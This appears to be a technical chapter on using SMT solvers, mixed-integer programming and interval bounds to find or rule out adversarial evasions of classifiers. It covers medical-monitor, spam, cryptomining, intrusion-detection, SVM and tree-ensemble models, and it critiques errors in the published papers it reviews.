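For a linear query over the reals, "unknown" means that the solver ran out of time or memory, or failed in some other way. Otherwise it would have reached an answer, because Dutertre and de Moura's arithmetic check always terminates and the SAT solver has only finitely many combinations to try. For a nonlinear formula, a solver may return "unknown" without reaching any limit. The SMT-LIB command `(get-info :reason-unknown)` returns the cause.

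A time-out is not evidence that the classifier is secure. Inverso and colleagues' proof about the reactor took five days, so a one-day limit would have stopped the solver before it finished. A query can run just as long when an attack exists but is rare. Any test that counts time-outs as failed attacks therefore makes the classifier look safer than the solver has shown it to be.

If the solver can't settle the query for changes of up to 20, it may still settle it for changes of up to 5. An answer of "unsatisfiable" then proves that no attack exists within that smaller range. The analyst can also divide the query, for example by giving one computer the patients over 60 and another the rest. An attack found in either part is enough to answer the whole query, but a proof of safety requires both parts to be unsatisfiable.

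Before version 5.0.0, two of Z3's parallel modes could loop forever on some problems. They now return "unknown" instead. Version 5.0.0 also treats the operating system's limit on processor time like Z3's own time-out setting, if the system sends a warning before it kills the program.

### Z3, cvc5 and checkable proofs

Since an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no input to test, an analyst without a proof has to trust the solver. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2023), solvers disagree with each other in the SMT competition every year, and testing them on randomly generated formulas often reveals bugs. Verifying the solvers themselves is unattractive, according to the slides, because the programs are large and a verified version would be slow or hard to improve.

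Alternatively, the solver can write out its reasoning as a proof for a much smaller program to check. One such checker, Carcara, has 12,000 lines of code, according to the slides. Checking a proof is also generally faster than finding it. For the two-rule query, the checker would confirm the arithmetic behind each conflict and then that no choice of p, q, r and s satisfies the resulting clauses.

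cvc5, an open-source solver and the fifth in a family called the Cooperating Validity Checker, puts particular emphasis on proofs. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* describes how earlier solvers often had to turn off important techniques to produce a proof, and even then left large gaps between the steps. The design introduced in that paper gives detailed proofs at an acceptable cost in speed.

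cvc5 has its own proof format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus, and a companion checker called Ethos. As cvc5's *Proof format* page for this calculus explains, Ethos can't yet check some of the solver's rules. The proof records each use of such a rule as a "trust" step, which asserts a formula without justification. Ethos then answers "incomplete", and it answers "correct" only if the proof has no such steps. cvc5 can also write proofs in a format called Alethe. cvc5's *Proof format* page for Alethe lists Carcara and the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq as ways to check them.

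Z3 can also return proofs, assignments and unsat cores. Its proofs have tended to use coarser steps, so a separate checker has more to reconstruct. Z3 is changing quickly, and the release list for the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library* dates version 5.0.0 to 17 July 2026 and version 5.4.1 to 11 November 2026. Analysts should therefore report the exact version with each result, especially for optimisation, because the 5.0.0 notes describe optimisation errors in earlier releases.

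Fedora (2026), a Linux distribution, packages cvc5 1.3.4 with the proof checker Ethos 0.2.3. Since version 1.3.0, cvc5 has had a safe mode that blocks features that are not robust or that lack full support for proofs and assignments. For a security claim, the analyst can run the query in this mode, keep the proof with the script, and accept the result only if Ethos outputs "correct".

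## Experiments on real data: finding attacks and retraining against them

The blood-pressure monitor example used a hand-written rule and two invented patients. Other researchers have run solvers on classifiers trained on medical and security data. Some searched for attacks on patient monitors, and others used the attacks they found to retrain a classifier until the solver could find no more.

### Altered readings in diabetes records

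In *PHASE*, Haque and Rahman study a controller that reads a patient's blood pressure, glucose and insulin, decides whether the patient is diabetic, and operates an insulin pump accordingly. They trained a decision tree on the Pima Indians diabetes data set, which has 768 records, and gave its rules to the solver Z3. For each record, Z3 searched for the smallest change to the three readings that would reverse the tree's label. Age, number of pregnancies and the other features stayed fixed.

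A second program checked whether the attack was realistic. A patient's readings rarely jump between measurements, so the controller accepts a new reading only if it is within a certain range of the last one. The Pima data has one measurement per patient, so Haque and Rahman estimated these ranges from two other data sets that follow patients over time. They counted a record as vulnerable if the altered readings were within the ranges and the attacker had access to every sensor involved.

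| Sensors the attacker can alter | Vulnerable records |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure, glucose and insulin | 190 |
| Blood pressure and glucose | 162 |
| Blood pressure and insulin | 118 |
| Glucose and insulin | 74 |
| Glucose | 68 |
| Blood pressure | 57 |
| Insulin | 29 |

An attacker with access to all three sensors can reverse the label for about a quarter of the records. This figure includes both attacks that make a diabetic patient appear normal, which silence an alarm, and attacks that make a healthy person appear diabetic, which could cause the pump to deliver unneeded insulin. Haque and Rahman don't give separate totals.

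The paper gives four examples. In one, a diabetic patient with a glucose reading of 187 appears normal when the attacker reports 110.56. The controller would have accepted anything from 70 to 310, so its check excluded very little. For another patient, the accepted range was only 109 to 123, and the check rejected Z3's attack, which needed a reading of 155. In a third, a reading of 154 becomes 123.5. This attack is described as failing the check, but the printed range is 102 to 182, so the attack should have passed.

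### Smallest change first, limits afterwards

The printed algorithm uses Z3 to find the smallest change that reverses the label, and only then checks whether the permitted ranges and the attacker's access allow it. If they don't, the algorithm reports the record as not vulnerable without looking for another attack.

Suppose an attacker can silence an alarm by lowering either the reported glucose by 15 or the reported blood pressure by 20, and the controller accepts a drop of at most 10 in glucose and 30 in blood pressure. The algorithm finds only the smallest change, the one to glucose, which the controller would reject. It never checks the larger change to blood pressure, which the controller would accept. This may have happened with the patient whose glucose had to reach 155, because the controller would also have accepted changes to blood pressure, and the paper lists no range for insulin.

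Adding the ranges and the access rule to the query would fix this by restricting Z3 to permitted changes. Without them, 190 is at best a lower bound, and it doesn't follow that more than 75% of the records are robust.

The counts also don't fit the algorithm as printed. If each record has one smallest change, involving a fixed set of sensors, then the 68 records vulnerable through glucose alone and the 29 vulnerable through insulin alone must be different records. An attacker with access to both sensors should therefore succeed on at least 97 records, but the reported number is 74. Haque and Rahman may have computed a new smallest change for each set of accessible sensors, which could explain the lower number, but the printed algorithm has no such step.

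Z3 took 2.21 seconds with rules for one measurement, 8.13 seconds for two and 33.17 seconds for three, so each added measurement made the search about four times as long. If that continued, seven measurements would take more than two hours and ten would take about six days. Haque and Rahman expect the method to handle ten measurements because the readings in their glucose data are at least an hour apart. Three timings are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support that expectation.

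### A classifier and an anomaly detector in one query

Haque and colleagues built a program called SHChecker for the healthcare system whose encodings appeared earlier. Unlike PHASE, it gives the solver the classifier, the plausibility check and the attacker's limits together.

The system they analyze has two parts. A classifier assigns the patient a status, such as "normal" or "high cholesterol", and an anomaly detector checks whether the readings resemble those of earlier patients with that status. To change the status from j to k unnoticed, an attack must satisfy

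status(true readings) = j AND plausible(true readings, j)

AND status(reported readings) = k AND plausible(reported readings, k).

The first line excludes patients whose true readings would already have set off the anomaly detector.

The detector uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in crowded regions into clusters and treats isolated points as outliers. For each status and each pair of sensors, SHChecker plots the training patients as points, clusters them and draws a tight polygon around each cluster. A patient's readings are plausible for a given status if, for every pair of sensors, the corresponding point lies inside one of the polygons for that pair and status.

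To express "inside a polygon" as a formula, SHChecker uses a standard method from computer graphics. Draw a horizontal line from the point to the right and count the edges it crosses. If the count is odd, the point is inside. For an edge that runs from a lower end (x₁, y₁) to an upper end (x₂, y₂), the line from (x, y) crosses it when

y₁ < y ≤ y₂ AND (x − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) < (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁).

The first part requires the edge to span the point's height, and the second requires the point to be left of the edge. Both parts are linear in x and y because the corners' coordinates are known numbers. The formula for the polygon joins the conditions for its edges with *exclusive or*, which is true when an odd number of the conditions are true.

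Take a square with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The line from (1, 1) crosses only the right-hand edge, so the point is inside. The line from (−1, 1) crosses both vertical edges, so the point is outside. Horizontal edges never count, because y can't be both greater than a number and at most that number.

The published version of the second condition has two signs reversed. It would put (1, 1) outside the square and (−1, 1) inside. The paper also prints a sample of SHChecker's constraints for six edges. Three correctly require the point to be to the left of the edge, but the other three require it to be to the right, so the sample doesn't show whether the error is only in the printed equation or also in the program.

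### What SHChecker found

Haque and colleagues used three data sets. The first, HealthGuard, is synthetic, with 17,000 records, eight sensors and six statuses. The second comes from the University of Queensland and has 209,115 records of 32 patients under anaesthesia. They used 26 measurements from it, and its labels are 58 combinations of alarms. The third is the Pima data. The classifier in the main experiments was a decision tree.

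One HealthGuard patient has high cholesterol, and the attacker wants the system to report high blood pressure instead. Against the tree alone, the attacker had to alter two readings. With the anomaly detector added, the attack still worked, but the attacker had to alter four readings, though none by more than about 8%. The patient's systolic pressure is given as about 76 and the diastolic as about 154, which is odd because systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. The paper elsewhere cites a diastolic pressure of 150 as an irrational reading, so the columns may have been swapped.

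In an example from the hospital data, the monitor should raise alarms for a pause in breathing and for a high volume of air breathed per minute. An attacker who changed eight readings by 2.1% to 9.9% could silence the alarm for air volume and cause three false alarms, but the alarm for the pause in breathing would stay on.

To find the least access an attacker needs, SHChecker starts with few accessible sensors and adds more until the query becomes satisfiable. The results for HealthGuard include

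| True status | Reported status | Sensors the attacker must alter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | High cholesterol | heart rate, glucose, alcohol |
| High blood pressure | Abnormal oxygen level | systolic and diastolic pressure, oxygen, breathing |
| High cholesterol | Excessive sweating | heart rate, breathing |

Haque and colleagues call the system "2-resilient" for the first of these goals, since altering two sensors is not enough. On the hospital data, making a normal patient appear to have low blood oxygen requires altering at least 21 of the 26 measurements. None of these attacks makes a sick patient appear normal, so the results don't show how many sensors an attacker must alter to silence every alarm. The printed algorithm checks one patient's readings at a time. An attack on a patient closer to a boundary might need fewer altered sensors, so a claim about all normal patients would require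 checking each one or using a query that treats the true readings as unknowns.

Solving took about a minute or less for HealthGuard and just over five minutes for 30 sensors on the hospital data. Building the formulas took much longer. At the largest sizes tested, extracting the cluster constraints took about six hours for HealthGuard and almost 30 hours for the hospital data. The tree needed a few thousand clauses for HealthGuard, while the clusters needed up to about a million. One reason is that the number of sensor pairs grows with the square of the number of sensors, from 28 for eight sensors to 435 for 30. However, the analyst has to build the constraints only once for each trained system and can reuse them for every patient.

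SHChecker found fewer attacks against a neural network than against a logistic regression, so Haque and colleagues recommend the neural network. But the solver used linear approximations of both classifiers. On the hospital data, the approximation lowered the neural network's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false alarms, from 0.98 to 0.89, so the count may omit some attacks on the real network. For logistic regression, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.87. Comparing the weighted sums directly would have avoided this loss.

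### Pairs of features and the access rule

Checking the clusters in pairs keeps the formulas manageable, but it can let through readings that are implausible as a whole. Suppose each of three readings is either high or low, and in every healthy patient an even number of them are high. For any two readings, all four combinations of high and low occur among healthy patients, so a patient with all three high passes every pair check. A detector that checked all three readings together would flag this combination, because no healthy patient has it.

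Haque and colleagues measured the loss from checking sensors in pairs by counting outliers in the existing records. In HealthGuard, checking pairs found 3,033 outliers and checking all the sensors at once found 3,178, so the pairwise total was about 95% as large. The figure for the hospital data was about 97%. The paper's text omits the diabetes data, where pairs found 32 outliers instead of 37, or 86%. These percentages compare totals and don't show whether both methods flagged the same records. They also come from ordinary patients, whereas a solver looks for any combination of readings that passes the check, including ones that no patient has.

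A test on the attacks themselves would be more informative. Haque and colleagues report that between 97.1% and 100% of SHChecker's attacks were also "successful" against the detector that uses all the sensors. If this means the attacks went unnoticed, checking pairs did little harm. But they explain the highest figures by saying that both detectors identify those inputs as attacks, which would mean the attacks failed, so the test doesn't settle how much harm checking pairs did.

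The access rule has a clearer error. The printed formula is "accessible implies changed", the backwards version described earlier. This also makes the limit on the number of sensors ineffective, because that limit counts accessible sensors, not altered ones. The only remaining limit is the percentage by which each reading can change.

The pseudocode in the same paper states the access rule correctly, since it fixes every inaccessible reading at its true value. The HealthGuard result for the patient with high cholesterol supports this version. Under the reversed rule, an attacker with access to one sensor could have altered the second, inaccessible one, and SHChecker would have reported an attack.

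However, the pseudocode miscounts the altered sensors. It adds 1 for each altered sensor and subtracts 1 for each unaltered one, then requires the total to be no more than the limit. With eight sensors and a limit of three, an attacker who alters five gets a total of 5 − 3 = 2, which is within the limit. Anyone who reimplements SHChecker from the paper should count an unaltered sensor as 0.

### Properties that hold for every input

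The queries so far start from the readings of a particular patient. Chen and colleagues instead prove claims about every possible input to their weighted-rule classifiers. They define five such properties:

- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. The property can also run the other way, so that raising the feature never raises the score.
- Stability: changing a chosen feature to any value at all moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
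- High confidence: if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing features that are cheap to alter doesn't silence the alarm.
- Redundancy: to silence a high-confidence alarm, an attacker must alter cheap features from several different groups.
- Small neighborhood: if every feature changes by no more than a small fraction of its standard deviation, the score moves by at most a fixed amount.

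To decide which features are cheap to change, Chen and colleagues considered what attackers would have to do or buy. For Twitter accounts that post spam, they analyzed 6,125 offers on an underground forum. An account with a name of at most four characters cost about $1,600 on average, while one with a longer name cost about $300. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The researchers therefore required that the classifier never rate an account as more suspicious for having more followers, so that an attacker who wants to use this feature has to pay for followers.

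The integer linear programming solver checks a property using two copies of the classifier, one for an arbitrary input and one for its altered version. The constraints require the two inputs to be related as the property describes and their scores to violate it. If the constraints have no solution, the property holds for every input. An SMT solver could answer the same query.

The protection depends heavily on the numbers in the property. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, 98% corresponds to a score of about 3.9, and the classifier raises no alarm when the score is below 0. For the spam accounts, the stability property allows one cheap feature to move the score by up to 8, so a classifier can satisfy it and still let a single change turn off a high-confidence alarm. The classifier that Chen and colleagues trained only for stability on these accounts fails the high-confidence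 test.

For web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, the stability limit is 0.1 for each of seven features, so changing all of them moves the score by at most 0.7. Since some pages score below 0, no page can score as high as 0.7, which corresponds to a confidence of about 67%. A classifier that meets this limit therefore raises no alarms at 98% confidence and satisfies the high-confidence property trivially. The stability limit itself protects the classifier's alarms, because a page that scores 0.1 or more stays above the threshold whichever single feature changes.

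### Retraining on counterexamples

A person had to choose the blood-pressure monitor's new threshold. Chen and colleagues automate the repair with a loop that alternates between solving and training.

1. A standard training program adds a tree to the classifier, and each of the tree's leaves becomes a weighted rule.
2. The solver looks for a pair of inputs that violates one of the required properties.
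3. If it finds one, the program identifies the rules that fire on each input and writes a constraint on their weights that rules out the violation.
4. The program retrains the classifier for one pass through the data, subject to all the constraints collected so far.
5. The solver checks the new classifier. Once it finds no more violations, the loop returns to step 1 and adds another tree.

In one example, a page with WebAssembly and three background threads gets a lower score than a similar page with one thread, although more threads should never make a page look safer. One rule fires on each page, so the new constraint requires the three-thread page's rule to have at least as much weight as the one-thread page's rule. This also removes other violations, because all inputs that fire the same rules get the same score.

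Step 4 needs gradients, which rules with sharp thresholds don't have. During training, the program replaces each test with a steep but smooth curve, then restores the sharp thresholds for the solver. Training can move the thresholds, and different rules may then fire on the same inputs, so the solver has to check the classifier again after each pass.

According to Chen and colleagues, the loop may fail if the constraints contradict each other. The constraints for these five properties can't, because setting every rule's weight to 0 satisfies them all. But that classifier would be useless because it would give every input the same score, so it also matters how much accuracy the retrained classifier keeps.

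### The cost in accuracy and time

The spam-account data has 40,000 accounts and 15 features. A standard XGBoost classifier caught 87.0% of the spam accounts and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the legitimate ones. After training for all five properties, the classifier caught 81.6% and raised false alarms on 2.4%. It misses 54 more of every 1,000 spam accounts, even when nobody is trying to evade it. In return, the training guarantees that an attacker cannot silence a high-confidence alarm by altering easily changed features from only one of four groups. An attacker who alters features from two groups, for example by writing a longer profile and posting more often, may still succeed.

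On the mining data, which has 4,000 pages, the classifier retrained with all the properties specified for this data still caught every mining page in the test set, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. This increase could matter a great deal in use, though Chen and colleagues describe the effect on performance as modest. If one page in 1,000 mines cryptocurrency, 100,000 pages contain 100 that should set off the alarm. The original classifier would add about 300 false alarms, and the retrained one about 3,200.

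The third data set has 422,672 web addresses posted on Twitter and 25 features. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of four properties and report none that satisfies all four. The classifier with the high-confidence property caught 97.6% of spam addresses, compared with 99.0% for ordinary XGBoost, and its false-alarm rate was 5.4% instead of 1.5%. A classifier trained without the features that attackers can change cheaply, which is a simpler defence, caught only 79.9% of spam addresses.

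For monotonicity alone, the loop has no advantage over XGBoost's built-in option. XGBoost's monotonic classifier caught 86.7% of the spam accounts with 2.7% false alarms, while the loop's caught 83.2% with 3.2%. The loop is useful for properties that XGBoost can't enforce.

| Data set | Median training time |
|---|---|
| Mining pages | 25 minutes |
| Spam accounts | 29 hours |
| Spam addresses | 3 days |

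Ordinary XGBoost training takes one minute. Most of the extra time goes into finding counterexamples, so Chen and colleagues use several shortcuts. The program first gives the solver 30 seconds and extends this only if the solver has neither found a counterexample nor proved the properties. For monotonicity, the program can check just the newest tree, because a sum of monotonic trees is monotonic. For high confidence, it trains the first six trees without cheap features, so the property holds automatically until the seventh is added.

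Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on examples that a gradient search had found to violate the properties. On the spam addresses, further searches found violations in all of these networks. In some networks trained on the smaller data sets, the search found no violation of a particular property, and Chen and colleagues recorded the result as unknown.

### Verified intrusion detectors

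Later work has applied verification to network attack detectors, many of which are neural networks. The guarantees vary in how much traffic they cover.

*PROTECTION* (Ibadulla and Asad, 2026) uses an SMT solver to check that no small change to a training example brings the classifier's output probability into a band around the decision boundary. It trains another classifier on the examples that fail, and repeats the process until every example passes with some classifier. The check applies only around the training examples, so a new connection needs its own check. An attacker might also try to influence which classifier handles the connection. Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues, in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*, replace the solver with interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each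 part of a neural network can produce. This is fast, but the bounds can be too wide to prove that a safe classifier is safe.

Another approach is to look for a region of inputs in which the label is guaranteed. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) tries this for a neural network that recognises anomalies in time series. Its constraints limit quantities such as the lowest and highest value at each point and certain weighted sums, and are meant to be loose enough to include most of the training data. The method produced results for only one type of anomaly.

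*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to Chen and colleagues' loop. It turns what an expert knows about an attack into a specification that the neural network must satisfy for all traffic fitting the description. For example, scans by nmap, a program that looks for open ports, consist of short exchanges in quick succession with packets of predictable sizes. The specification requires the alarm to be on for any traffic with these timings and sizes, whatever its other features. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for neural networks, then checks whether the network satisfies the specification.

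Flood and colleagues use a gradient search to find counterexamples and add them to the training data, whereas Chen and colleagues turn each counterexample into a constraint on the classifier. Training on counterexamples makes the network more likely to satisfy the specification but can't ensure it, so Marabou must verify the network afterwards. Before this training, the nmap detector satisfied none of the specified properties, even with narrower limits. Afterwards, Marabou verified that it met the specification, and the detector made no errors on basic nmap traffic in the test data. Flood and colleagues don't find this accuracy surprising, because such scans are all much alike. More usefully, they report that their verified detectors outperformed a comparable state-of-the-art detector by 40% on data sets other than the one used for training.

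Conditions that contain *or* remain a problem for the verifier. If each of the first ten packets can travel in either direction, Marabou needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks to cover every combination. Flood and colleagues allowed only four common combinations, which reduced the number of checks to 16. Those four cover about 60% of the malicious training data, so the proof doesn't apply to the rest.

Their specifications also depend on a person who examines each counterexample. If it describes impossible traffic, such as a connection with a negative duration, the person rewrites the specification to exclude it. Some specifications needed more than 40 such revisions before Marabou could verify them. Each revision narrows the claim, so a mistaken one could exclude traffic that an attacker can send.

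## Kernel machines and tree ensembles

Linear SVMs, single trees and small rule sets produce formulas that solvers handle well. Kernel SVMs with curved boundaries and ensembles that sum hundreds of trees are common in security and much harder to analyze. The SVMs require nonlinear arithmetic, while the ensembles require only linear arithmetic but have an enormous number of possible leaf combinations.

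### What a kernel does to the formula

A kernel SVM compares the input with some of its training examples, known as support vectors. The kernel is the function that measures how similar two examples are, and the score is a weighted sum of these similarities. With support vectors s₁ to s_N, weights c₁ to c_N and an offset b, the alarm is on when

c₁k(s₁, x) + … + c_N k(s_N, x) + b > 0.

The three usual kernels are

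linear: k(s, x) = s · x

polynomial: k(s, x) = (s · x + r)ᵈ

radial basis function (RBF): k(s, x) = e^(−γ‖s − x‖²)

Here s · x is the sum of the products of matching features, and ‖s − x‖² is the squared distance between the two examples. With the linear kernel, the terms combine into one weight per feature, which gives an ordinary linear SVM.

A polynomial kernel gives a polynomial inequality. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, use a small classifier with two features, four support vectors and a squared kernel:

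score = 0.000536(8x + 7y)² − 0.00378(10x − 4y)² − 0.000923(8x + y)² + 0.00417(9x − 5y)² + 3.33

The SMT-LIB name for this kind of arithmetic is QF_NRA, for quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that a procedure can decide every such formula, but the standard general procedure, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can be extremely slow. It divides the input space into regions where no polynomial changes sign and tests one point in each. In the worst case, the number of regions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features n, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ), which is 16 for two features and more than four billion for five. Modern solvers try to avoid building most of the regions, but a classifier with hundreds of features is still far too large for the procedure to be guaranteed to finish in a practical amount of time.

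A classifier with an RBF kernel has one exponential for each support vector, and a large training set can produce thousands. In logistic regression, the exponentials could be dropped because only their order mattered. Here their sizes matter too, because the classifier adds and subtracts them. Logicians don't know whether any procedure can decide every formula with real exponentials.

The solver dReal avoids this question by allowing a small error, δ, which the analyst chooses. It returns either "unsatisfiable", which has its usual meaning, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that a solution exists if every constraint is relaxed by δ. Suppose the attacker needs a score of at most 0, the lowest score within the limits is 0.0004, and δ is 0.001. No attack exists, but dReal may return "δ-satisfiable" because a score of 0.0004 satisfies the relaxed constraint.

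A defender can therefore rely on an "unsatisfiable" result, but has to check any reported attack by running it through the classifier. If the alarm stays on, the defender can try again with a smaller δ. dReal needs lower and upper bounds on every variable. It splits these ranges into smaller and smaller boxes, discarding any that can't contain a solution, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of features.

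### Bounding the score over a whole region

Ranzato and Zanella use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once, using an approximate description of the set. If the lowest score it gives is above the threshold, the alarm is on for every input in the set.

In their example, the input is x = 5, y = 1, with a score of about 1.64, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 1. So x lies between 4 and 6, and y between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

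| Dot product | Its range | After squaring | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x + 7y | 32 to 62 | 1,024 to 3,844 | 0.55 to 2.06 |
| 10x − 4y | 32 to 60 | 1,024 to 3,600 | −13.61 to −3.87 |
| 8x + y | 32 to 50 | 1,024 to 2,500 | −2.31 to −0.95 |
| 9x − 5y | 26 to 54 | 676 to 2,916 | 2.82 to 12.16 |

Adding the last column and the offset of 3.33 gives a score between −9.22 and 12.73. This range includes 0, so the result is "don't know". The actual score stays between about 0.9 and 2.3, so the alarm can't be turned off. The calculated range is too wide because it treats the four rows as independent. The lowest values in the second and fourth rows can't occur together, because the second needs x = 6 and y = 0 and the fourth needs x = 4 and y = 2.

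With only two features, multiplying out the squares solves the problem. The score becomes about −0.065x² − 0.028xy + 0.069y² + 3.33, and interval arithmetic then gives it a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.6. But a squared kernel on a 784-pixel image has 307,720 such terms, and a ninth-power kernel has more than 10²⁰.

Ranzato and Zanella's program, SAVer, instead combines intervals with affine forms, which keep track of how each quantity depends on each feature. Write x = 5 + e₁ and y = 1 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. The first dot product is 47 + 8e₁ + 7e₂, and its square is

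2,209 + 752e₁ + 658e₂ + (8e₁ + 7e₂)².

The linear part stays exact. Only the last term, which lies between 0 and 225, is approximated, as 112.5 ± 112.5. After weighting, the four multiples of e₁ are about 0.40, −3.48, −0.61 and 3.00, which nearly cancel. The score lies between about 0.14 and 3.25, which proves that the alarm stays on.

Ranzato and Zanella give a slightly narrower range, 0.20 to 3.07, because they let the last term vary only from 1 to 225 and make similar slips in the other squares. These slips don't change the conclusion. A second example in the paper has a more serious error. It gives 14 as the upper bound of (1 + 2x − y)² − ¼(2 + x + y)² for x and y between −1 and 1, but the value at x = 1, y = −1 is 15. The calculation subtracts one approximation error from another as if the two always varied together, when it should add their sizes. A verifier that did this could certify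 an unsafe classifier. The first example adds the sizes correctly, so the mistake may be confined to the printed calculation.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe classifier safe, and complete if it settles every case. Verification with interval arithmetic, done correctly, is sound but not complete for curved decision boundaries. It is both sound and complete for a linear SVM with two labels, because each feature appears only once in the score, which makes the interval arithmetic exact.

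With more labels, even exact ranges for each label's score may not be enough to prove which label wins. Suppose the attacker can choose between two images. Label A scores 3 and label B scores 2 in the first, and they score 1 and 0.5 in the second. A wins both times, but its scores range from 1 to 3 and B's from 0.5 to 2. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that A always wins. Bounding the difference between the two scores would prove it, since A's score exceeds B's by 1 in the first image and by 0.5 in the second.

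### What the bounds prove in practice

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the test images that each SVM labels correctly. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change all 784 of them by up to a fixed amount. Zanella, in a shorter paper also called *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, lists the results for the RBF kernel:

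| Largest change to each pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.03 | 99.19% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.07 | 67.76% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

Each image took about 0.42 seconds regardless of the size of the change, whereas a solver's running time is much less predictable. At 0.10, the remaining 84% of images are undecided. Some can be attacked and others are safe but can't be proven so with these bounds, and the figures don't show how many are in each group.

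On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, SAVer proved a smaller share of images robust. The difference was also clear when the attacker could change only a frame around the edge of the picture, which digits leave mostly empty but clothes often extend into.

SVMs trained on more images were provably robust on a smaller share of images. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting. Looser bounds could also explain part of the decline, because a larger training set gives the SVM more support vectors, and each one adds approximation error.

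They also compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a program that computes similar bounds for neural networks, on the first 100 test images. At a change of 0.03, SAVer proved 100% of the images robust for the RBF kernel and 96.7% for a ninth-power polynomial. DeepPoly proved about 80% robust for a network trained to resist attacks and 10% for an ordinary one. A higher percentage can come from a more robust classifier or from a verifier with tighter bounds, so these results don't establish that SVMs are safer.

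Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, obtain tighter bounds for curved boundaries. Their program, SDVer, looks for the lowest score within the attacker's limits. It treats intermediate results, such as distances and exponentials, as separate variables. It then drops the equations that connect them and instead adds the amount by which each equation is violated, multiplied by a weight, to the score. These added terms are zero for any actual input, so the minimum of the new problem can't be higher than the true lowest score. SDVer adjusts the weights to raise this minimum, and if it rises above 0, no input within the attacker's limits can turn off the alarm.

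On four two-label problems, such as telling a 4 from a 9 or a shirt from a coat, SDVer proved the same share of images robust as SAVer for linear kernels, the same or a slightly larger share for polynomial kernels, and a larger share for RBF kernels. Each test used only the first 100 images, and Liu and colleagues report no advantage in speed. Their method also leaves an image undecided if even the best choice of Lagrange multipliers can't raise the bound above 0.

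### One tree and many trees

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* points out that security operators widely use random forests and boosted trees, while most robustness research concerns neural networks. Boosted trees, such as those XGBoost builds, are the sums of trees described earlier. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained on different random samples, and the solver can treat this average as a sum too.

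A single tree is easy to attack because the attacker can check its leaves one at a time, which takes at most 24 checks for a tree with 24 leaves. With 100 such trees, the attacker needs to find one leaf from each tree so that their scores add up to a low enough total, and there are 24¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹³⁸. Each leaf covers a box, meaning a range for every feature. Most combinations are impossible because no input lies in all their boxes, but the search still has to rule them out.

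*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that this problem is NP-complete. Like the earlier argument about rule sets, the proof turns any SAT problem into a classifier, here with one tree for each clause. With 13 clauses, for example, the leaf where a tree's clause is false scores −13 and every other leaf scores 1. The total is 13 if all the clauses hold, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. An input with a positive total therefore solves the SAT problem, and finding the smallest evading change is at least as hard as finding such an input.

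### Three ways to search

Suppose an alarm is on when the outputs of two trees sum to more than 0. The first tree gives −1 if x < 3 and 2 otherwise. The second gives 2 if x < 3 and −1 otherwise. The sum is 1 for every input, so no input evades the alarm.

An SMT solver considers x < 3 and x ≥ 3 separately and finds that both cases fail. If the classifier has 30 such pairs of trees, with each pair testing a different feature, a plain DPLL(T) solver may have to rule out more than a billion combinations, as it may with Monniaux's chain of stages.

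Mixed-integer programming can avoid this. Let t be 1 when x < 3 and 0 otherwise. The total is

−t + 2(1 − t) + 2t − (1 − t) = 1,

and t cancels. As with whole-number features, the solver first allows fractional values of t, and here that is enough to show that the total is always 1. With 30 pairs, the total is 30 and the solver still doesn't have to try any combinations. When fractional values don't settle a query, the solver branches by fixing a variable at 0 or 1.

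Kantchelian and colleagues' full encoding has one 0-or-1 variable for each distinct test and one variable for each leaf. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. If t is the variable for a test, the leaf variables on the test's "true" side add up to at most t, and those on its "false" side to at most 1 − t. Once the solver has fixed the test variables, these constraints force one leaf variable in each tree to 1 and the rest to 0. The solver can also use this encoding to minimise the number of altered features or the size of the change.

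The third method is a search built for trees. It relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, some point lies in all of them. The program can build a combination one tree at a time, checking each new leaf against those already chosen. To decide which combination to extend, it takes each combination's total so far and adds the lowest leaf value still available in each remaining tree. In the example, this gives −2 at the start, which is too low. Choosing −1 in the first tree requires x < 3 and leaves only 2 in the second, so the total is 1. Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis published in 2021, works in roughly this way, extending the most promising combination first.

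If an analyst stops the search early, a mixed-integer solver or Veritas can still report the best attack found so far and a bound on what any attack could achieve, while an SMT solver returns only "unknown". The pairwise check on boxes is not enough when a constraint links several features, such as a limit on the total cost. A mixed-integer solver handles such constraints easily if they are linear.

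SMT solvers have the advantage of exact arithmetic. Mixed-integer solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers and allow small constraint violations, so Kantchelian and colleagues keep altered features 0.0001 away from the trees' thresholds.

### How large an ensemble can be

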